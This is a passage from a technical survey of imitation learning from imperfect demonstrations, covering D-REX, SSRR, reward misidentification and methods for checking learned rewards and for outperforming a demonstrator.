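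Most of the benefit on the box task came from the content of the critiques, not their wording. Shuffling the critiques among the recorded pairs cut success to 56%, about the level of plain cloning. Reducing each critique to a single number gave 64%, but replacing it with three category labels gave 82%, slightly more than the critique itself. The full text did better than categories on six of the eight tasks, so wording may still help on other tasks.

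Good critiques also require knowledge of the task. When Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the critiques for the box task, success with the same small language model was only 55%. The advice o4-mini gave on movement agreed with the rule-based program's just 19% of the time. The program works from measurements such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, and someone has to decide which actions are good given those measurements. That is close to designing a reward, which imitation learning is meant to avoid.

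The method depends less on a clean set of expert demonstrations. In one test, Yang and colleagues selected stretches of data in which the program had rated several consecutive actions as good, and treated them as expert data. On the box task, when only a third of the selected data came from the real expert, critiques still raised the success rate of cloning from 50% to 71%.

Unlike T-REX, this method has no mechanism for outperforming its expert. The penalty disappears once the learner's actions fit the expert's comments as well as the expert's own actions do. Yang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore limits how much worse than the expert the learner can be, but does not show that the learner will outperform the expert.

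## Making the ranking by adding noise to an imitator

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, which takes time, produces mistakes, and is hard when the demonstrations are all about equally good. D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues published later the same year, makes its own ranking. It trains an imitator, adds different amounts of noise to the imitator's behaviour, and ranks noisier behaviour as worse.

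### The steps of D-REX

1. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations, which in the experiments were 1,000 recorded steps on MuJoCo or ten games on Atari.
2. The program runs this clone with noise. At each step it replaces the clone's action with a random one, with probability ε. The MuJoCo experiments used 20 evenly spaced noise levels and five runs at each. The Atari experiments used five levels from 2% to 100% and 20 runs at each.
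3. Every run with less noise counts as better than every run with more noise. Runs at the same level have no order.
4. A network learns a reward from these 100 runs, using T-REX's snippets and ranking loss.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy on that reward.

This method can improve on a uniformly mediocre demonstrator. Suppose an owner always drives the cleaning robot forwards at speed 3, using a control stick that allows any speed from 10 backwards to 10 forwards. Random stick positions average to zero, so the robot's average speed is 3 without noise, 1.5 with 50% noise and 0 with 100% noise. A reward that rises with speed fits this ranking, and reinforcement learning may then raise the speed to 10.

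The result depends on what random behaviour looks like. If the stick only went forwards, from 0 to 10, random positions would average 5, so the noisier runs would be faster than the owner's and the robot would learn from the ranking to slow down. D-REX therefore works only if the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and the clone gets steadily worse as the noise increases.

Brown and colleagues support the second requirement with a calculation. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β in every state, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes is

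T · (1 − β(1 − ε))

With β = 0.6 and T = 100, the clone makes 40 mistakes without noise, 70 with 50% noise and 100 with full noise. Without the assumption of many actions, their formula implies that noise adds mistakes only if β is greater than one divided by the number of actions. They also cite an upper bound on how far a clone's errors can compound. This bound rises with the noise, but that doesn't prove that the actual errors compound more.

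### Results on nine tasks

The demonstrations came from partially trained reinforcement learning agents. Brown and colleagues first report that the clones' true returns fell almost steadily to the level of random play as noise increased. They then ran the whole method and, for the Atari games, also trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every step to check whether D-REX had learned anything beyond staying alive.

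| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | Reward of 1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | not tested | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | not tested | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 1 | 801 |
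| Space Invaders | 930 | 426 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, although the scores are again the best of three training runs. Its largest gain on a simulated robot was on HalfCheetah, where its return was 418% higher than the demonstration's. The clone did much worse than the demonstration on that task, so the method can succeed with a poor clone if noise makes the clone's performance even worse. On Pong, D-REX scored lower than both the demonstrations and the clone.

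On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, agents rewarded only for survival also beat the best demonstration. D-REX scored about a third higher than those agents, so it had learned more than survival, but much of its lead over the demonstrator on these games could come from lasting longer. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that D-REX learns more than survival. A player can idle in them indefinitely, and agents rewarded only for survival scored almost nothing, while D-REX still beat the best demonstration.

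The Hopper result is less certain. D-REX's returns there had a standard deviation of 1,574 across 20 test runs, and GAIL, which doesn't extrapolate, scored higher.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues also added four recordings per game of a player doing nothing, and ranked these below everything else. They had found that the learned reward function often gave a small positive reward for staying alive, and that the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. They acknowledge that adding these recordings puts some knowledge of the task into the reward.

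### SSRR fits a curve to the decline

A ranking shows which of two runs is better, but not by how much. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) argue that D-REX wastes information by ignoring the size of the noise. They consider one run at each of three noise levels and hold the predicted returns of the first and last fixed. The ranking loss is lowest when the middle run's predicted return is halfway between them. This is true whether the levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, even though a run with 1% noise should be nearly as good as one with none.

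The second case couldn't arise in D-REX's MuJoCo experiments, because Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 30 percentage points. The runs with 0% and 1% noise would each be compared only with the random run, so training would not push their predicted returns apart. But the general complaint is fair, since D-REX never learns how steeply performance declines as noise increases.

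Chen and colleagues measured the decline directly on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. They trained policies fully on the true reward, added noise, and recorded the true return. An S-shaped curve called a sigmoid fitted the results very well:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c sets the curve's height, k its steepness, x₀ its midpoint and y₀ its vertical offset. The curve's average R², the share of the variation it explains, was 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX.

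Their method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), returns to adversarial imitation. It has three phases:

1. AIRL trains on the suboptimal demonstrations and supplies both a policy and a first reward. The program runs this policy at many noise levels and scores every run with AIRL's reward.
2. SSRR fits a sigmoid to those scores. This smooths out irregularities in AIRL's reward.
3. A new network learns a reward whose total over each run matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level. If the curve stands at 900 for 20% noise, for example, every 1,000-step run with 20% noise gets a target of 900, and a 100-step snippet from it gets 90.

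Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the new reward. No run in the training data has a target above the curve's value at zero noise, so any improvement on the demonstrator again depends on extrapolation.

AIRL's reward is a weak point because AIRL trains it to separate the demonstrations from the current learner. By the end of training, that learner behaves much like the demonstrator, so the reward may be unreliable in the unusual states that noisy runs reach. Chen and colleagues' variant, Noisy-AIRL, adds noise to some of the learner's runs during training, at levels up to 25%. An importance weight, π(a | s)/π_η(a | s), where π_η is the noisy policy, corrects for the actions that the noise made more or less frequent. For example, if a learner with two possible actions takes the first 90% of the time, 20% noise lowers that to 82%, so the first action gets a weight of 1.10 and the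 second a weight of 0.56. The weight doesn't correct for the change in which states the learner visits, which is useful because the discriminator has to be trained on the states that noisy runs reach.

### SSRR's results in simulation

The table compares the two methods on three simulated robots. The correlations are between the learned reward's predicted returns and the true returns, averaged over five trials.

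| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX return | SSRR return | D-REX correlation | SSRR correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.023 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.621 | 0.970 |

SSRR's returns were about 2.6 to 3.3 times the best demonstration's and 1.8 to 2.1 times D-REX's. However, Chen and colleagues learned five rewards with each method and trained a policy only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. A user without the true reward couldn't make that choice.

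In their abstract, they also report a correlation of about 0.75 for earlier work, but D-REX's three correlations in the table average only 0.48. The difference comes mainly from Hopper, where their introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.797. D-REX got that result when it was trained on runs from AIRL's policy instead of a clone's.

The improvement has different causes on different robots. On Hopper, the source of the runs mattered most. With runs from a clone, SSRR's correlation was −0.050, as bad as D-REX's. With runs from Noisy-AIRL, D-REX's correlation rose to 0.880. On Ant, the curve mattered too. Given the same Noisy-AIRL runs, SSRR reached a correlation of 0.970 and D-REX only 0.199.

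Chen and colleagues changed the Hopper and Ant tasks so that a run no longer ends when the robot falls. They explain that if falls ended runs, a run's true return would be almost proportional to its length, so any constant positive reward would correlate with it nearly perfectly. Their test is therefore stricter than the original D-REX experiment on Hopper, where a reward could look accurate just by giving longer runs higher totals.

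### Noise on a physical robot

Chen and colleagues also taught a Sawyer robot arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five weak strikes that barely cleared the net. They then added smooth random disturbances, at nine levels, to the arm's speed commands, because uniformly random joint speeds were not an option on this arm.

The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations. The paper claims 40% more topspin, but its proxy for topspin, the ball's downward acceleration, was only 14% higher. Gravity accounts for part of that acceleration, so the spin may have risen by more than 14%. The SSRR policy succeeded on 75% of its strikes, compared with 20% for AIRL. The comparison of speed and spin includes only the SSRR policy's successful strikes. Still, the result shows the approach can improve on a human demonstrator outside a simulator.

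Running a robot with random actions can also damage it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) avoids this by running the noisy clone inside a learned model of the environment. It compares only runs that begin in the same state, so a favorable starting state can't make a noisier run look better. It also ranks the human demonstrations above all of the clone's runs.

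### Worse imitators without noise

*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), by the SSRR team, describes two weaknesses of adding noise. First, the effect of noise depends on when it occurs. Random actions hardly matter if a robot is idle for those two seconds, but they could ruin a manoeuvre. Second, random behaviour is not the worst possible. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards does worse, and noise is unlikely to produce an example of that.

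S3RR, an extension of SSRR, trains several AIRL policies that should differ in quality instead of adding noise to one. It makes a policy worse by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a heavier penalty on large network weights. The rest of the method is the same as in SSRR. S3RR needs only four or five levels of quality, compared with SSRR's 21 levels of noise, but each level requires a separate AIRL training run.

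| How the policies get worse | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Larger weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The best demonstration scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant. The weight penalty worked very well on HalfCheetah, with 2.8 times SSRR's return, although the SSRR figures come from the earlier paper, which used different demonstrations. On Ant, all three alternatives fell below the demonstrations' average. Their returns are so close that the ant may have stood still with all three, which earns about one point per step.

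The order of the policies was sometimes wrong too. Chen and colleagues report that AIRL did well with weight penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. A method that assumed quality falls as the penalty rises would label a good policy as the worst.

A high correlation also didn't guarantee a good policy. On HalfCheetah, a reward with a typical correlation of 0.936 led to a return of 573, and one with 0.941 led to 2,853. Correlation measures how well a reward scores a given set of runs, but reinforcement learning can lead the robot to behave in ways not found in that set.

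### Does noise make behaviour worse?

The plots in the D-REX paper are the most direct support for the premise, but they cover only clones of half-trained agents. Even for these clones, a little noise helped. Brown and colleagues write that clones without any noise often get stuck in Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the player must press a button to release a new ball, and a clone that never presses it never continues the game. They therefore used 2% as their lowest noise level on Atari.

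The sigmoid measurements cover more tasks but use fully trained policies, which noise can hardly improve. A sigmoid also moves in only one direction, so SSRR couldn't represent a return that rises with noise and then falls.

In more recent work, described earlier, Crowley and colleagues discarded noise-based rankings that contradicted a game's score or result, which suggests that they didn't trust noise alone. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tested T-REX, whose reward-learning step D-REX borrows, on progressively worse subsets of demonstrations. T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah, while the paper's own method tended to do better on most of the other tasks. That experiment tested learning from poor data but didn't test whether noise puts runs in the right order.

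### A steady decline can still teach the wrong reward

A deeper problem remains even if the premise is true, as a hypothetical example illustrates. A task has two states, and the agent chooses Good or Bad once in each, earning 1 for Good and 0 for Bad. The demonstrator picks Good 90% of the time in the first state but only 30% in the second, and the clone copies these probabilities exactly.

| Noise | Good in first state | Good in second state | Return |
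|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

The demonstrator is better than random play, and the return falls steadily with noise, so both of D-REX's requirements hold. But in the second state, noise improves the choice, because the demonstrator does worse there than a coin toss.

Suppose the learner compares clean runs with fully random ones, and its reward can give each choice in each state a separate value. With enough data, the ranking loss is lowest when the value of a choice is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the clean runs to its frequency in the random ones, up to an additive constant for each state. The value of Good is then higher than that of Bad by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in the first state, and lower by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in the second. A policy optimised for this reward always picks Good in the first state and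 Bad in the second. It scores 1.0, below the demonstrator's 1.2 and no better than random play.

Intermediate noise levels don't help, because every increase in noise makes Good more common in the second state. SSRR has the same problem. If AIRL's training succeeds, its reward for each choice is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of making it. In the second state, the average reward falls from −0.61 for the clone to −0.78 for random play, even though random play picks Good more often. AIRL's reward is lower for choices the demonstrator makes less often, even when they are better, and the curve SSRR fits to that reward has the same error.

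Having more actions wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the second state has ten actions, and the demonstrator picks Good 30% of the time and one particular wrong action 70% of the time. Random play picks Good only 10% of the time, so noise makes behaviour worse in both states. But Good is three times as common in the clean runs as in the random ones, while that wrong action is seven times as common, so the wrong action gets the higher reward. If the demonstrator spread the 70% evenly over the nine wrong actions, each would be rarer than in random play, and the reward would favour Good. D-REX can therefore correct mistakes that are spread over many actions, but it can still reward a systematic error even when the demonstrator is better than random overall.

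As with the ten tables, an assumption about the reward can help. If the learned reward had to give Good the same value in both states, it would depend on the total number of Good choices, which is 1.2 in the average clean run and 1.0 in the average random one. Good would get a positive value, and the optimised policy would score the full 2.0. Neural networks share what they learn between similar states to some extent, which may be why D-REX works well for running, where moving faster is better in nearly every position. The network has less to share when an owner detours around one particular table. Noisier runs go straight past that table more often, so the learned reward favours the detour.

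### Ordering recordings by time

The order in which a learner produced its recordings also provides a ranking without any labelling. As described earlier, T-REX did about as well with this ranking as with the true one on most MuJoCo tasks. Time order compares the demonstrator with an earlier stage of practice instead of with random play, which can change the result. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example once picked Good 60% of the time in the first state and 10% in the second, and both rates have since risen. A reward learned from early and late runs then favours Good in both states, and the optimised policy scores 2.0. But if the demonstrator began by choosing at random and picked up the bad habit later, a reward learned from time order contains the same mistake as one learned from noise. Time order also requires recordings of the practice itself, which many data sets don't have.

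In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), an observer sees a learner's successive policies and looks for the reward that explains each change. This method uses the direction of every update to the policies, whereas a ranking uses only their order.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer in principle. They first assume only that the learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero. An observer can then reliably find the best action by guessing whatever the learner last did in the same state. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards because, as with the robot that always docks, the behaviour doesn't show how the worse actions compare with each other.

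The observer can recover more if the learner's choices eventually become noisily rational. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate values with increasing accuracy by counting how often the learner takes each action. Both models assume that practice eventually removes systematic errors. Neither fits an owner who has steered the robot for years and still nearly always takes the long way round the table when the straight route is better.

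## When the extrapolated reward prizes the wrong thing

T-REX and D-REX both train a policy on a learned reward, and that policy soon behaves in ways that don't appear in any recording. A reward can rank every recording correctly and still give the wrong score to this new behaviour. Suppose the cleaning robot moves along a line with its dock at position 10, and three recordings end at positions 2, 5 and 8. The true reward is minus the distance to the dock, so the recordings score −8, −5 and −2. A learned reward equal to the position minus 10 gives the same three scores, but a robot trained on it drives past the dock and keeps going. At position 15, the learned reward is 5 and the true reward is −5.

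More recordings that end short of the dock wouldn't expose the mistake. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this failure *reward misidentification* in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The learned reward does well on comparisons held back from training, but a policy optimised for it earns little true reward.

### Other ways to get a bad policy

A wrong ranking can also lead to a bad policy. For example, T-REX failed on Enduro with human rankings, but so many of the pairs were in the wrong order that the failure is weak evidence about how well the method extrapolates.

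Another possibility is that the reward is sound but reinforcement learning fails to find the behaviour that scores highest under it. To check for this, Tien and colleagues train a second policy on the true reward and score both policies with the learned reward. If the worse policy gets the higher score, the learned reward is at fault. On HalfCheetah with their largest data set, the policy trained on the learned reward had a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward also scored higher under the learned reward, at 816 compared with 191, so they attribute the failure to the optimisation.

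*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the training reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, and it will fail when the coin is elsewhere.

### Pong, Hero and Q*bert

In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins. T-REX's demonstrations were all defeats, by 6 points at best and about 16 on average. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, which they attribute to overfitting. A likely reason is that close defeats last longer than 21–0 defeats, so among defeats, longer games tend to be better. A long, even game was still better than the demonstrated defeats, and T-REX lost by only 2 points.

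The same bias towards long games would hurt a player who can win, because a quick victory ends the game. This could explain why the D-REX agent and the agent rewarded only for survival both lost in the D-REX experiments, even though the demonstrator won on average.

T-REX's score of 0 on Hero is harder to interpret. Brown and colleagues suspect poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, in which the player explores a maze, blows up walls and rescues people. Their learned reward tracked the true score less closely on Hero than on most other games. But they didn't check whether the learned reward was higher for better playthroughs than for the agent's own, so weak policy optimisation could also be the cause.

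In Q*bert, by contrast, the T-REX agent scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration, even though its learned reward predicted true returns poorly. The agent had learned to score repeatedly by making an enemy called Coily jump off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. The D-REX agent's high score came from what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q*bert, they report that D-REX beat the best demonstration by an average of 39% across the Atari games. Including it would raise the average to about 400%.

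A high score is evidence that the method found the demonstrator's intention only if agents trained on unrelated rewards would have scored much lower. This condition fails on Q*bert, where the agent rewarded only for survival scored about 20 times as much as the best demonstration, even though its reward contained no information from the demonstrator. T-REX also scored twice as high on Q*bert with the faulty human ranking as with the true one.

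### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien and colleagues tested whether misidentification persists when the data are good. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, recorded it at six noise levels from 0% to 100%, and labelled each pair of recordings by true return. The labels in their main experiment therefore contained no mistakes. Because the recordings included the expert's own behaviour, the learner only had to match its best demonstrations to succeed.

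The three main tasks use simulated robot arms. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. The table shows results with 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three seeds. Each pair of numbers lists the result for the policy trained on the learned reward first, then the result for the policy trained on the true reward.

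| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Total learned reward | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

On every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score, so the failure came from the reward. The Reacher arm folded up and spun, and the Feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The Feeding failure is the same mistake as in the dock example. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward reducing the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance.

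More data raised accuracy without reliably improving the policy. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised accuracy on Reacher from 94% to 97%, but the policy's true return fell from −13 to −43. The success rate rose from 6% to 60% on Feeding but never exceeded about 1% on Itch Scratching.

#### Distractor features

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The network also received *distractor features*, such as joint angles and rotation speeds, which don't affect the true reward. In the recordings, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, and the network learned this correlation. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the learned reward. If speeds in the recordings stay below 5, speed adds less than 0.05 per step, too little to change the order of most pairs. But a policy that rotates at a speed of 1,000 would gain 10 per step, more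 than it could get by reaching the target.

Removing all the distractors from Reacher greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them didn't help on Feeding, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on. On Itch Scratching, the network's inputs contained all the necessary information, but the network couldn't combine them to detect a scratch. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

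Leaving out a relevant feature is also harmful. When the reward network received no information about the food, the Feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

#### Small ranking errors

Wrong rankings can also make misidentification worse. Tien and colleagues simulated a ranker whose random errors mislabelled about 3% of pairs. The learned rewards were at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as those trained with perfect labels, but they produced far worse policies. Held-out accuracy was generally a poor guide to policy quality, and some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5%.

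These results don't show how often misidentification occurs, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit it. There was little misidentification on HalfCheetah with the two larger data sets. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a feature the network receives directly. This may also be why T-REX and D-REX do well on running tasks.

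#### Keeping the learner near the recordings

Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the learner for leaving the recorded behaviour. They trained a discriminator to tell the recordings from the behaviour of a policy trained on the learned reward, then used its output as a penalty when training a new policy. None of the penalty strengths they tried helped, and they report that the learner also exploited errors in the discriminator. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, this one stayed fixed while the policy changed, so it was never trained to recognise the new behaviour.

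### Later tests

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured how much a learned reward relies on a misleading feature. In one task, a simulated robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, which is always red during training. A reward learned from comparisons ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly when the larger cube was red, but only 54% when the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so far below half that the reward must have been mostly following colour.

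Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the baseline methods, because every new comparison had the same link between size and colour. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference.

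ReCouPLe ranked 82% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly with 1,000 comparisons per task, and 91% with 2,000. Part of the gain over 54% came from adding a second training task in which the larger cube was blue, since training on both tasks without reasons gave 60%. When only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, ReCouPLe still ranked 78% correctly.

Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the baselines' rewards. But these policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they had less chance to discover a behavior like Reacher's spin. A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that human reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

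The same problem occurs in rewards for language models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward to pick the odd one out of five foods, where the other four always came from one category, such as fruit. The reward apparently learned to pick whatever wasn't fruit, and on other categories it often did no better than chance. A reward trained with the paper's own method, which also uses unlabelled examples from the new categories, learned the intended rule.

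Much larger reward models for robots still have trouble with subtle differences in behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues that such models need examples of bad behaviour, compared three of them with human preferences. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks, but did worse when good execution was harder to judge. The paper attributes this to the models giving too much weight to signs of progress and too little to behaviour that people find unacceptable.

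### Checking a learned reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough, because a reward also has to be reliable for whatever behaviour optimisation produces. Several other checks are available, but each misses some problems.

#### Plots of predicted against true return

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX's predicted returns with true returns on Atari, as they had on MuJoCo, and again included trajectories better than any demonstration. If the reward extrapolates well, predicted returns keep rising with true returns beyond the demonstrated range. This happened on five of the eight Atari games, but not on Pong, Hero or Q*bert.

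This check needs the true reward, which someone using imitation learning doesn't have. It also needs better trajectories, which came from agents trained on the true reward. That training doesn't encourage agents to spin an arm or prolong a game of Pong, so the plots can look good even if the learned reward overrates those behaviours.

Tien and colleagues show that the choice of test behaviour can change which learned reward appears more accurate. They used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states and actions. On Feeding, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that policy training produced (0.164 against 0.130).

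#### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows which parts of the input affect the learned reward. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues covered one small patch of the screen at a time with the background colour and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the T-REX reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks. They also looked for the screens with the highest predicted reward. In Space Invaders, the top screen had no aliens left, although no demonstration had cleared all the aliens.

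These maps show where the reward is sensitive, but not whether a change there raises or lowers it. The T-REX reward for Pong favoured stalemates, even though its map looks sensible, highlighting the ball and the paddles. On Q*bert, the maps highlight various stairs, and Brown and colleagues found no clear meaning in them.

Tien and colleagues used a more informative version that keeps the sign of each feature's effect at each time step. On Feeding, it showed that moving the spoon further in the same direction nearly always raised the reward, although the effect should have reversed once the spoon had passed the mouth. Noticing this requires knowing what the correct pattern looks like, and camera images don't have labelled features like these.

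#### Comparison with a survival reward

D-REX outscored agents rewarded only for survival on every Atari game except Pong. This rules out the explanation that D-REX merely learned to reward survival, but it doesn't rule out other wrong rewards, such as one for spinning. The comparison also requires the true reward to score the agents.

#### Fresh comparisons on the learner's own behaviour

A person can also compare the trained policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. This comparison needs no reward function, and it tests the learned reward on the behaviour that optimisation found. Anyone who watched the Reacher arm spin would see that it wasn't reaching for the target.

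This error is easier to find than to fix. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, ranked them with the old ones by true return, and trained both the reward and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the policies still performed poorly, even though the reward's error on held-out comparisons stayed very low. One possible reason is that a network can fit new comparisons by lowering its reward only near the behaviour they show. In the dock example, it could lower the reward at position 15 and still reward position 20.

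A fresh comparison can also miss an error that hasn't yet done any harm. T-REX's Pong agent lost by 2 points and its best demonstration lost by 6, so a competent judge would prefer the agent. That preference would match the learned reward, so the judge would have no sign that the reward was higher for long games than for winning.

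## What it takes to exceed the demonstrator

A learner can exceed its demonstrator without being good at the task. T-REX's Pong agent, for example, beat its best demonstration and still lost the game. Exceeding the demonstrator can mean that the learner's average return is higher than that of the average demonstration, the best demonstration, or the best policy among those that produced the data. Brown and colleagues define the first two separately in their D-REX paper.

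The best demonstration and the best policy are easy to confuse, because each recording is only one sample of what a policy does. The cleaning robot that tosses a coin in the hallway has an average return of 8.2, but half its runs go straight to the dock and earn the maximum return of 9. A large set of its recordings will almost certainly include one of these perfect runs, which no learner can beat. A learner with an average return of 8.6 is still better than the policy that made the recordings.

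In a small set of recordings, the best one can return less than the demonstrator's average. If the coin-tosser makes three recordings, there is a one in eight chance that all three include a wait. The best of them then returns at most 8.1, so an exact clone, which averages 8.2, beats it without improving on the demonstrator.

The table lists the main ways to improve on the demonstrations and what each needs.

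| Route | What it can achieve at best | What it needs besides the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching all the data | Equal the average demonstration | Nothing |
| Selecting the good data | Equal the best source, or combine the best parts of several | Scores, a ranking, the demonstrators' identities, or an assumption about which data are good |
| Taking the most common action | Beat every source | Errors that are rarer than the right action in each state |
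| Using known good and bad features | Beat every source | A list of features and the direction in which each affects the reward |
| Extrapolating a learned reward | Beat every source | A ranking, and a reward that stays accurate beyond the recordings |
| Rewarding exploration | Beat every source | A task in which unfamiliar states tend to be good |

Selection can make the learner better than the average demonstration, but it can use only recorded behaviour. The last four routes in the table replace the goal of matching the data with a different one.

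### Taking the most common action

In the one-state example, AIRL's learner picks Good only 60% of the time because of its bonus for randomness. A new policy trained on the same f without the bonus always picks Good, because Good has the higher value.

The gain can be large even if no demonstration is free of errors. Suppose a task consists of 20 such choices, and the demonstrator gets each one right 60% of the time. The average demonstration contains 12 correct choices, and about one in 27,000 contains all 20, while the new policy gets all 20 right every time.

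The same step also makes the new policy choose wrong every time where the demonstrator chooses wrong most of the time. If the demonstrator gets each of 20 choices right only 46% of the time, the average demonstration has 9.2 right choices and the new policy has none.

When there are several demonstrators, a policy that copies their most common action at each point can outperform all of them. Suppose a home has three tables, and each of its three owners takes a needless detour around a different one. At every table, two of the three owners walk straight past, so a policy that follows the majority takes no detours. Nobody has to label the detours as errors, but the owners must have different bad habits, because if they all detoured around the same table, the policy would too.

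On longer tasks, a policy that optimises AIRL's reward can differ from one that takes the demonstrator's most common action in each state. When f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, it is never positive, and it is closest to zero where the demonstrator is most predictable. Suppose a demonstrator takes a short route 60% of the time, and on it twice picks at random between two equally good ways round an obstacle. The other 40% of the time, the demonstrator takes a long route with no further choices. Ignoring the discount, the total reward is ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.9, for the short route and ln 0.4, or about −0.9, for the long one. The new policy therefore takes the long route, although the demonstrator usually takes the short one.

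A behavioural clone can directly take the most common action, which Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* as the best that cloning can generally do with several noisy demonstrators. Brown and colleagues expect a clone to do at most slightly better than the average demonstration, and only if the demonstrator's mistakes are spread almost evenly at random. Their Atari clones, which chose a single action for each screen, clearly beat the average demonstration on Pong and Q*bert but fell below it on four of the other five games. A clone's own prediction errors can cancel the gain.

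The same effect occurs in generative models, which usually draw their output at random from learned probabilities. Lowering the *temperature* favours the likelier options. With two options, for example, a temperature of 0.2 raises the probability of the likelier one from 60% to 88%. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that at low temperatures it could sometimes play better than every player in its data. They explain this as a kind of majority vote among the players. Chess players make many different mistakes, so the vote tends to filter them out, but a mistake that most players made in the same position would win the vote.

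### Knowing which features are good

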